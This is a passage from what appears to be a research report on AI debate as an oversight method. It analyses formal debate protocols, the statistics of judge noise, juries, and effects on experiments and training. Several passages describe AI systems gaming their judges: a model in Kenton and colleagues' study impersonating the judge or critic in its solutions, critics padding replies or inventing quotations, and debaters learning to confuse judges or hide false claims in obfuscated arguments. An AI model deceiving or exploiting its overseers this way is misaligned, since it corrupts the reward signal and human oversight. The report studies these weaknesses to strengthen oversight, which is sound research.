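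Written reasons could show that a judge had noticed a new piece of evidence, but a plausible reason for a new verdict doesn't prove that the reason caused it. Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. Asking for reasons after every reading might also fix the debate in the judge's memory, so collecting them only in the final session would be safer.

Even if every flip were a correction, the flip rate would still matter to anyone who relies on a single reading, because they would use the uncorrected first verdict. If judges improve on a second reading, the remedy is more careful reading before they vote, whereas random flips call for more verdicts. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts, since they then produce less data. The experiment could address this by having a random half of the judges read each transcript twice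 before every verdict. If incomplete reading causes most flips, those judges should flip less often than the others and be right more often from the first session.

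## What the proofs about debate assume of the judge

Theorists have proved that in certain formal versions of debate, an honest debater can win even though the judge checks only a tiny part of the argument. The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Some of them also require "stability", a term that here does not refer to the consistency of judges.

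People use the word for three properties: retest agreement, insensitivity to irrelevant changes, and robustness. An experimenter would measure the second with altered copies. Robustness is a property of the procedure that combines the judge's answers, and it means the result stays almost the same when those answers change slightly.

Retest agreement and insensitivity to speaking order are separate properties. A judge who always sides with the first speaker has perfect retest agreement but reverses every verdict when the speakers swap places, while a judge who tosses a coin is unaffected by the swap but repeats only half of their verdicts. A procedure may also lack robustness even with a very reliable judge. Someone who misjudges one clause in 1,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a contract of 1,000 clauses. A single mistake can change the result of a procedure that approves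 the contract only if every clause passes, but it barely affects one that reports the share of clauses that pass.

The conditions in the theorems concern robustness. The assumption about the judge's own consistency is in the definition of the oracle, which is either a fixed function or a source of independent random answers.

### Judges who never vary

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a deterministic program, so the same transcript always produces the same verdict. They showed that such a judge, with limited time, could settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters had unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains problems that need a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous number of steps.

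*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols meant to let an honest debater win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes. In the simplest one, debater A carries out a long plan and writes down the result of every step. Debater B names one step that A supposedly got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Every step passes if A followed the plan, but if A lied about the outcome, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B can find it by carrying out the plan too.

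If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, this protocol is only as reliable as the judge is on the most error-prone step, because a debater chooses what the judge sees. Suppose the judge errs 2% of the time on each of 999 steps and 40% of the time on one other. A dishonest B will name that step and win 40% of the debates, although the judge's average error rate across all the steps is about 2%. An average flip rate from a retest would understate the risk in the same way.

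*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right answer. Its main theorem is that this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

The judge again checks one step. Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate where she lied. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes 20 bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

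Around 20 queries is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, though the paper gives it as the number needed for any problem with an input of that length, however complex. If checking the answer took a circuit with a trillion gates (a million squared), the same method would need about 43 queries.

All of these counts assume that the judge correctly reads each bit it looks at. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a randomised judge, but the only randomness is in which bits it reads. They prove that if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, even a randomised judge that may give the wrong answer a third of the time must read at least about 17 bits.

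Random misreadings would favour a lying Alice. If the judge misreads each bit with probability 1%, the judge has an 18% chance of misreading Bob's 20-bit number. The judge then checks the wrong gate, probably finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. An honest Alice would lose at most about 3% of the time, because a judge who misreads the number just checks another correct gate.

Software could follow Bob's pointer without error, leaving only the final check to a person. In a real debate, though, that check is a judgement about a claim, and the paper lists the cost of such judgements as an open problem.

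### A judge whose answers vary

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also proved a theorem for judges who vary. In this theorem, each question has some probability of a "yes", and the oracle's answer is an independent draw each time the question is asked. The retest formula p² + (1 − p)² comes from this same model.

Their example is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step asks whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw, and debater A must state how likely a human judge is to say yes. If A says 75%, and about three-quarters of the judges asked say yes, A was right. Variation in the judges' answers does no harm here, even if each judge would repeat their answer only 62.5% of the time.

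The theorem defines the right answer to the whole problem as the one the plan would reach with this oracle more than two-thirds of the time. It does not require the oracle to be correct. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake about a study, a debate that reproduces the mistake still satisfies the theorem.

The difficulty is that tiny errors in A's stated probabilities can add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz. Take any other oracle, O′, and find the question on which its probability of a "yes" differs most from that of the real oracle, O. Switching oracles must change the plan's result by less than K times that difference:

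|P(plan says yes with O) − P(plan says yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference on any question)

The conference version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) illustrates this with a survey. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the average answer, but a single error changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose 100 people would all say no, and then each is given a 1% chance of saying yes. The expected share of yeses rises by one percentage point, while the chance of an odd number of yeses rises from zero to 43%.

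Every plan satisfies the condition for some K, since a K roughly proportional to the number of steps is always large enough. But the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

A claims that the plan's answer is yes, and B disputes it. The debate then goes through the plan in order:

1. A states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", given the results so far.
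2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two, drops any whole part and records a "yes" if the result is no higher than A's probability. Neither debater can rig the draw as long as the other's number is random.
3. B accepts the step or challenges A's probability.
4. A challenge ends the debate. The verifier puts the question to human judges many times and compares the share of yeses with A's figure. B wins if the gap reaches a set tolerance, and otherwise A wins.
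5. If B never challenges, the result recorded at the last step decides the debate.

An honest A wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent if the right answer is yes, and at most 40% of the time against an honest B if it is no. The proof starts from the two-thirds in the definition of a right answer and subtracts 1/150 for small errors in the stated probabilities. It then multiplies by 0.98 twice, once to allow for a bad estimate by A and once for an unrepresentative sample of human answers. That leaves about 63%, which is rounded down to 60% in the theorem. If separate debates were independent, taking the majority result of about 130 of them would raise the 60% to 99%.

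### Twenty million answers

The number of human answers needed for a challenge does not depend on the length of the plan, but it is very large. The paper sets d to 150K, rounded up. The tolerance is 1/(4d), and the number of answers is 192 × d² × ln 100. For K = 1 this gives

d = 150

tolerance = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points

answers = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

At 50 cents per answer, settling one disputed step would cost about $10 million. For K = 2, the number of answers quadruples and the tolerance halves.

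Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not intend these constants as a recommendation. They checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language for computer-verifiable proofs, and advise anyone in doubt to trust the constants in that version. The published figure is also loose. The proof requires the share of yes answers to fall within 1/1,200 of the true probability 98% of the time, which takes about 2 million answers by an ordinary normal approximation.

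The Lean version differs from the paper in other small ways. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it covers the protocol's correctness but not its memory use, and counts only oracle queries towards running time. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". A verified proof makes a mathematical error very unlikely, but it can't show that people behave like the oracle.

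Because the tolerance is so narrow, the theorem needs the probability behind each answer to hold steady to within a fraction of a percentage point, and collecting more answers would not remove that requirement. Suppose A correctly predicts that 75% of people will see a flaw in a study, but by the time of the challenge the judges are tired and only 74.5% do. With 20 million answers, the verifier will detect the half-point difference almost every time, and the honest debater will lose. Learning, fatigue and feedback could all shift the probability by more than the tolerance allows.

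### What counts as an independent answer

One person could not supply the answers, both because there are so many and because a judge who remembers the question will tend to repeat the first answer. If the judge remembers perfectly, the share of yes answers is either 0% or 100%, so an honest A who said 75% loses every challenge. Perfect retest agreement would break this protocol if it came from memory.

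The 2024 version of the paper describes the oracle as a process that picks a random person and asks for their judgement. If each person answers only once, the answers can be independent, and no one can be influenced by remembering an earlier answer. The probability of a "yes" then reflects both differences between people and inconsistency within each person. It is 75% if three-quarters of people always say yes and the rest always say no, and also if everyone says yes on three readings out of four. Retest agreement is 100% in the first population and 62.5% in the second, but the protocol works equally well in both.

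Retest agreement matters when the same small panel has to represent everyone. Suppose a company asks each of its 1,000 raters once. If 750 of them always say yes, A can learn the exact share of yes answers and state it. If each rater instead says yes 75% of the time, the share varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and an honest A who says 75% is within the tolerance of 1/600 only about 9% of the time.

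Using a different person for each question also changes what counts as the right answer. Suppose half of all raters find a flaw in every caffeine study and the other half find none. Any one rater would include all the studies or none. A plan that sends each study to a new person would include a random half. The theorem guarantees that the debate matches this mixed result, which no individual would have reached.

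The formal model treats two phrasings of a question as two separate questions, and no theorem requires the oracle to give them the same probability. If people respond to irrelevant wording, the right answer as the theorem defines it depends on the question's phrasing.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem of obfuscated arguments by having debater A write out the entire argument. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part must be false but nobody can tell which. Earlier protocols allowed this because they let the debaters break a question into subclaims and examine only a few of them, which takes much less work.

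Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't identify which without factoring the number, which could take too long to be practical.

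Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by letting the opponent be uncertain. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. If Alice has hidden one false claim among a hundred, Bob can give each a probability of 99%, and she gains little unless she knows which one is false.

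In every round except the last, the protocol compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave before. Alice earns a reward if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and pays a penalty if they are inconsistent in the other direction. The possible rewards grow each round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. A human judge answers only in the last round, where Alice's reward is

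a × (J − p)

Here J is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 otherwise, p is Bob's probability, and a is 1 if Alice called that probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Bob receives the opposite amount.

The protocol works only if Alice can find a ρ-stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are coordinated.

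This definition, corrected in a revision dated July 2026, limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. An earlier preprint instead limited changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities (how likely one is given the others), which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error. Anyone who relies on the earlier version should check which definition they are using.

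The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two-thirds of them do, overturning the majority means discrediting one-sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are always wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time. The conclusion is then four times as likely to be wrong as any one favourable study, so ρ = 4.

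The same reasoning works for any share s of favourable studies above one-half, and gives ρ = s / (s − ½). With 90% of studies in favour, ρ is 2.25, and with 55% it is 11. This calculation does not involve the judge, so when only a slim majority of studies favour a claim, a perfectly consistent judge does not make the argument for it any more stable.

An honest Alice needs stability to be sure of winning, but Bob can defeat a false argument without it. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Claims that rest on mathematical proofs may be among those rejected, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and debate the rest.

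### If the judge slips in the last round

The judge in the last round is a fixed function, so the theorem assumes perfect retest agreement. The analysis below drops that assumption and is new to this report. It uses the published rewards and assumes that the judge gives the opposite of their usual answer with probability e, independently of everything else. The flip rate between two readings is then 2e(1 − e), or nearly 2e when e is small.

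The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth, meaning the number of times the debate breaks a claim into subclaims. To see why, write δₖ for the error in Bob's probability at level k, with d at the top and 0 at the bottom. Alice always picks the subclaim where Bob is furthest from the truth and correctly says which way he is wrong. Her average rewards are

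at the start: (1 − δ_d) / ρ^(d+1)

at each level k from d down to 1: at least δₖ/ρᵏ − δₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹

in the last round: δ₀

The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, or 0.39% of the largest amount at stake in the last round.

If the judge slips with probability e, Alice's average reward in the last round falls from δ₀ to δ₀ − e. For example, suppose the right answer is yes and Bob puts 99.9% on it. Alice calls this too low, as she should. But a judge who slips 2% of the time says yes only 98% of the time, so she loses 1.9 points on average for being right. Her guaranteed payoff becomes

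1/ρ^(d+1) − e

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guarantee no longer holds at a slip rate of 0.39%, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.78%.

Alice can do better if she knows the judge's slip rate, e. She can call Bob's probability "about right" whenever his error is too small to outweigh the noise. This lowers her guarantee to (1/ρ) × (1/ρᵈ − e), which stays positive until e reaches 1/ρᵈ. At a slip rate of 0.39%, her guarantee is still 0.29%. The table gives the slip rate at which it reaches zero.

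| ρ | Depth d | Alice ignores the noise | Alice allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.02% | 0.10% |

A dishonest Alice can also exploit noise. If Bob correctly puts 100% on a true subclaim, she can call this too high and gain e on average, because the judge sometimes says no by mistake. If neither debater adapts, the payoffs for honesty and dishonesty could overlap once e passes about 0.2%, again for ρ = 4 and d = 3. Bob might avoid the loss by allowing for the judge's mistakes in his probabilities, but these would have to stay consistent with what he said in earlier rounds, and it is an open question whether he can always manage that.

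Slip rates below 1% may be less demanding than they look beside the retests of fingerprint examiners and translation raters, who changed 10% or more of their answers. Those people were judging difficult items, while the last question in a debate is supposed to be easy. In the paper's example about code review, the judge ends up checking which version of a software library is in use. Fingerprint examiners hardly ever changed their decisions on clear cases. A retest of judges on short, final-round questions would therefore be more informative about this protocol than a retest on whole transcripts.

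### Correcting for a known slip rate

If the slip rate is known and is the same for yes and no, there is a simple correction. The protocol replaces the judge's answer J with

J′ = (J − e) / (1 − 2e)

J averages 1 − e when the right answer is yes and e when it is no, so J′ averages 1 and 0 respectively. The reward depends on J only through a × (J − p), so using J′ in place of J returns every average payoff to its noise-free value, and the theorem's guarantees hold again. With a slip rate of 10%, a "yes" would count as 1.125 and a "no" as −0.125.

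The correction restores the averages but leaves individual payoffs noisy. At a slip rate of 10%, J′ has a standard deviation of 0.375, nearly a hundred times the guaranteed payoff of 1/256. Developers would have to average about 9,000 debates to reduce the standard error from this noise alone to the size of that payoff.

The slip rate also has to be known very accurately. If the protocol assumes 10% and the true rate is 10.3%, the remaining bias is nearly as large as the payoff the theorem guarantees. Measuring the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points would take around 23,000 independent repeats, and would still give only the average over many questions. Alice picks the question that reaches the judge, and if she picks one on which the judge slips 20% of the time, the bias is 0.125, or 32 times the guaranteed payoff.

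Rescaling can therefore make the theorem hold in a simple model of noise, but it would be hard to rely on when slips cluster on particular questions, as the fingerprint results suggest they do. Making the argument more stable or the debate shallower would help more. In the table, lowering ρ from 4 to 2 at depth 3 raises the tolerable slip rate sixteenfold.

### Errors that more readings do not fix

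Asking a judge the same question repeatedly shows which answer the judge usually gives. If that answer is wrong, repetition only makes the wrong result more certain, and the protocol needs a different question. For example, a judge who always believes a character's stated motive will keep misjudging why Pashkov sold the arms, but might correctly answer whether the Cubans were later caught with them.

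Neither kind of oracle described so far accounts for such errors, because the human answer is the standard of correctness for both. The 2024 version of the doubly-efficient paper raises the question of whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say they are interested in protocols that reduce the effect of systematic human errors.

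One approach is to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. An extra rule favours Bob. Before the judge answers anything, he commits to a test that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

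If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. An argument that rests on a single human judgement will usually fail, because Bob can mark that question, but one with several independent lines of support may survive. As with ρ-stability, some true claims will lose because there is too little evidence for them.

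A list of every question Bob marks would be far too long to write down. In practice, one could save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it whether to reject the judge's answer to each question. Resetting the copy after every question keeps its replies consistent, and testing it on random questions shows whether it rejects too many. But the copy would still have to anticipate a great deal before the debate began.

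The assumed error rate, ε, also depends on whether one counts the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions judges receive once AI systems have trained to win debates. Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in 200, mostly ones with confusing double negatives. Then ε = 0.5% would be a fair assumption for ordinary questions, but if debaters learn to end every debate with a double negative, the judge could be wrong almost every time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but the error rate on those questions remains an assumption.

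In one objection, the human judge is like an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and Alice can't prove the answer without the oracle. Questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can mark all of them, and Alice loses. This requires Bob to know the topic before he commits to his test, as he does in the version with the saved copy. If only questions that come up in debates about this program counted, he couldn't mark them all. But people would then have to be reliable on a much narrower set of questions, which is harder to justify.

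Another objection is that nobody can check ε, because many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's judgements. A retest would help a little, since a flip rate of 10% implies an average error rate of at least 5% for single readings. But it can't detect errors that judges repeat every time, which are the errors this approach is meant to handle.

A better check would be to answer a random sample of questions with far more effort, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time, and then measure how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. This works only where extra effort produces better answers and the sample comes from the right range of questions. Another option is to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the work can tolerate, but not whether people make fewer errors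 than that.

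## What judge noise does to results and training

Take two judges who are both right 84% of the time, the accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured in human debates. The first has the same 16% chance of a lapse on every transcript. The second is always right on 84% of the transcripts and always wrong on the other 16%. If each judge could read every transcript five times, independently, and the majority of the five verdicts counted, the first judge's accuracy would rise to

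0.84⁵ + 5 × 0.84⁴ × 0.16 + 10 × 0.84³ × 0.16² ≈ 97%

The second judge's accuracy would stay at 84%. Both judges score 84% on a single reading, so checking those verdicts against an answer key won't show which judge is which. Comparing each judge's verdicts across two readings will, even without a key, because the first judge will repeat about 73% of their verdicts and the second will repeat all of them.

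Real judges presumably fall somewhere between the two, and retest agreement gives only a rough idea of how much extra readings would help. Suppose a judge is 84% accurate, with half of the errors systematic and the rest lapses spread evenly over the other transcripts. Retest agreement is then 85%, and a majority vote over five readings raises accuracy to 91%. A second judge is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the transcripts and 40% of the time on the rest. This judge is also 84% accurate, with 83% retest agreement, but voting over five readings raises accuracy only to 86%. On the difficult fifth, where the judge is usually wrong, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

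Extra readings of a transcript also can't make up for arguments missing from it. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate too early, after a single round, so anyone else reading the transcript would lack the same evidence.

### Smaller gaps between protocols

Let a be the accuracy judges would have if they always gave their usual verdict, and let e be the rate at which they slip and give the opposite one. If slips are equally likely on every transcript, an experiment with one reading per transcript will measure

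measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × a

Any gap between two protocols therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With a slip rate of 10%, accuracies of 60% and 50% become 58% and 50%, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. (The flip rate would be 18%.)

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 605 verdicts per protocol instead of 385, an increase of a little over half. The proportional increase is larger when judges are more accurate. For true accuracies of 84% and 74%, the number needed rises from about 260 to 480, because slips also move both figures closer to 50%, where results vary most by chance.

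Published accuracies already include the judges' slips. If the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment slipped 10% of the time, the measured 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy would correspond to 92.5% and 80% without slips, and the gap would widen from 10 points to 12.5. Someone who plans to collect one verdict per question should expect the 10-point gap, while someone who can collect many independent verdicts per question might get closer to 12.5.

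Noise can also create a gap in accuracy between protocols. Suppose judges would be right 85% of the time under either protocol if they never slipped, but they slip on 5% of debates and 15% of consultancies. Measured accuracy would be 81.5% for debate and 74.5% for consultancy. In this case, debate makes judges more consistent without changing what they usually conclude. A few extra readings of each consultancy would remove most of the difference.

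Khan and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this happened in their study. They labelled the causes of all 161 wrong verdicts among 953, allowing more than one cause per verdict. Inattention contributed to 25% of the errors in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Given the overall error rates of 12% and 22%, inattentive errors affected about 3% of debates and 2.4% of consultancies. These rates are nearly equal, which suggests that debate's advantage didn't come from reducing inattentive errors. In consultancy, the most common problem by far was that the judge couldn't extract the key evidence. But the labels cover only wrong verdicts, so they miss cases where a judge overlooked a quotation and then guessed correctly.

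Noise shrinks measurements of bias even more, because they compare two verdicts and either can be a slip. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) derives the correction for AI judges that fail to react to a flaw in a response. If b is the share of flaws the judge ignores and CR is the share of verdicts it repeats when nothing has changed, the share of ignored flaws that can be distinguished from chance is b × (2CR − 1). With a slip rate of 10%, CR is 82% and the factor is 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. A judge that ignores half of all flaws would appear to ignore 32%.

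### Noise in training rewards

Suppose that, in debate training, a new tactic would beat the old one in 55% of debates if the judge never slipped. With a slip rate of 10%, it wins 54%. The better tactic still earns more reward on average, but detecting its advantage takes about 1.6 times as many debates as it would with no slips. With a slip rate of 30%, the tactic wins 52%, and detecting its advantage takes 6.25 times as many.

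This reassuring result depends on the debaters being unable to affect the slip rate. Suppose a judge slips after 5% of clear debates and 30% of confusing ones, and the slips favour neither side. A dishonest debater who argues clearly wins 5% of the time, and one who makes the debate confusing wins 30%. The dishonest debater will therefore learn in training to confuse the judge, even though the judge is unbiased. The honest debater has the opposite incentive, so the outcome depends on whether it is easier to create confusion or to clear it up. In 9% of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues labelled, even an attentive judge would have found an exchange hard to follow.

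A preference for a certain style is more obviously exploitable. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues estimated that extra length moved judges 11.1 percentage points towards the longer side (confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). If the effect is real, a debater that pads its speeches will win more often whichever side it argues. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so their experiment can't show whether debaters would learn them in training.

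Another common method is to generate many attempts and keep the one the judge scores highest, which favours attempts the judge happened to overrate. If 16 attempts are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's score will be about 18 points too high on average.

Judge errors matter more when good answers are rare. Suppose one draft in 1,000 solves a hard problem and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of drafts. Only 9% of the drafts that the judge approves will be right, because there are about ten mistaken approvals for every correct one. If the judge rereads the approved drafts and its errors on the two readings are independent, 91% of the drafts it approves twice will be right. If the errors are systematic, the judge will approve the same drafts again and the share will stay at 9%.

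### Debate training with an AI judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model is trained on the decisions of a judge whose errors repeat. The judge was an AI system, so the results apply to people only by analogy. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each answer was correct and did not change during training. The researchers used the right answers only to track accuracy.

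In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange, and a debater's reward was the share it won. For an evenly balanced exchange, averaging eight independent verdicts cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 50 percentage points to about 18.

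Averaging did not stop the model from exploiting errors the judge made every time. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments it inserted into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. The two-point advantage over the baseline is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

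Debate worked this well only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, exploited the judge's preference for length and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this here, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

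When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff, sometimes by inventing quotations. Letting the first debater respond to the critique raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without that extra turn.

Noise may also slow training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing an AI judge of the correct answer, and the critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange, which amounts to a retest, so its votes could help distinguish the two explanations. A stubborn judge would mostly vote 8–0 against a correct critique, while a noisy one would often split its votes.

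### Confidence in a wrong answer

People also make errors that more effort doesn't remove. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability, saw the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%.

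Half of the participants also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. Those participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting all of the model's answers would have scored 75%, so the participants' roughly 1,700 total hours of research did not help them do better than that.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The suggestions may have contributed, since experts thought only 39% of those offered for the model's wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

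The experiment had no retest, but errors of this kind would probably recur. Someone who always defers to the model would repeat every verdict and be right 75% of the time. The errors also seem to have depended more on the question than on the person, since the log-odds of a correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. If so, asking more people the same question would correct few of the mistakes.

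None of this tested debate, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight as a whole. Their preliminary experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, came closer to a test of debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

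### Several people or one person several times

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that debaters will steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), he proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy. He said that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that jurors share. Liu and colleagues cite his paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

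When all the judges are 84% accurate, whether a jury beats one judge who rereads the transcript depends on where the errors come from:

| Source of the errors | Retest agreement | Between-judge agreement | One person, five readings | Five people, one reading each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lapses | 73% | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| Fixed errors that differ from person to person | 100% | 73% | 84% | 97% |
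| Fixed errors that everyone shares | 100% | 100% | 84% | 84% |

Asking several people works better than asking one person repeatedly when each person has different fixed errors. In the top row, the two methods are equally good in theory, but a jury is easier to arrange because its members can't remember each other's verdicts. Researchers can use the two agreement rates to tell all three cases apart without an answer key. Real judges will make a mixture of these errors, but the larger the gap between retest agreement and between-judge agreement, the more a jury should help.

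A jury is more likely than a single juror to reach the wrong verdict on transcripts that mislead most people. If each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, a jury of five is wrong 68% of the time and a jury of 25 is wrong 85% of the time. Such transcripts may be rare at first, but training against a jury rewards debaters for producing more of them. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the same concern about assuming that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions.

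Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI systems that do safety research are trained to win human approval, the training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also argue that reviewers share biases, so approval from several reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks.

There is little evidence about how often human debate judges make the same errors. Carro and colleagues' panels of three reached 62.5%, about what we would expect if the judges voted independently, but 72 panels are too few to show much.

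AI judges often share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three general-purpose language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also make good judges appear to fail together. Across seven sets of questions, no jury's median verdict clearly beat the best single judge.

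*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a jury whose errors are correlated. The formula assumes that the chance of a correct vote varies across items according to a beta distribution. With five votes that are each 84% accurate, the jury is 97% accurate if errors are independent, 93% if their correlation is 0.1, and 86% if it is 0.5.

In one of the paper's examples, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example of correlation between votes reducing the benefit of voting, because the judge started below 50%. With two possible answers, five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

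Noise and bias can also occur together. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of AI judges for 60 debates. Only 38.3% of decisions were unanimous, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although the topics were meant to be balanced. More votes might have settled the split decisions, but the jury would probably have kept favouring the opposition. The researchers did not rely on the jury for their main findings.

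When several judges vote on whether to approve an output, an alternative to majority voting is to treat the output as suspect if even a few of them object. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes AI judges that approve almost everything and recommends this rule for them. Suppose each of five judges independently objects to 40% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. A majority objects to 32% of the bad outputs, while at least two judges object to 66% of them and only 2% of the good ones. The rule doesn't work for a verdict between two answers, because an objection to one is a vote for the other.

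### Dropping inconsistent judges

Researchers could also use retests to decide whose verdicts to keep, much as Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the raters in PluriHarms. The case is strongest when consistency is very low, because a judge who repeats only 52% of their verdicts can't be right more than about 60% of the time if the two readings are independent and equally accurate.

A filter based on consistency can remove the better judge. Suppose one judge has an 80% chance of being right on every transcript, with random lapses, and another is always right on 75% of transcripts and always wrong on the rest. The first judge's retest agreement is 68% and the second's is 100%, so the filter would keep the second judge, who is less accurate. Taking the majority verdict from five independent readings would bring the first judge's accuracy to 94% and leave the second's at 75%.

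Giving inconsistent judges less weight has the same drawback. When jurors' errors are independent, the best weight for a juror with accuracy p is

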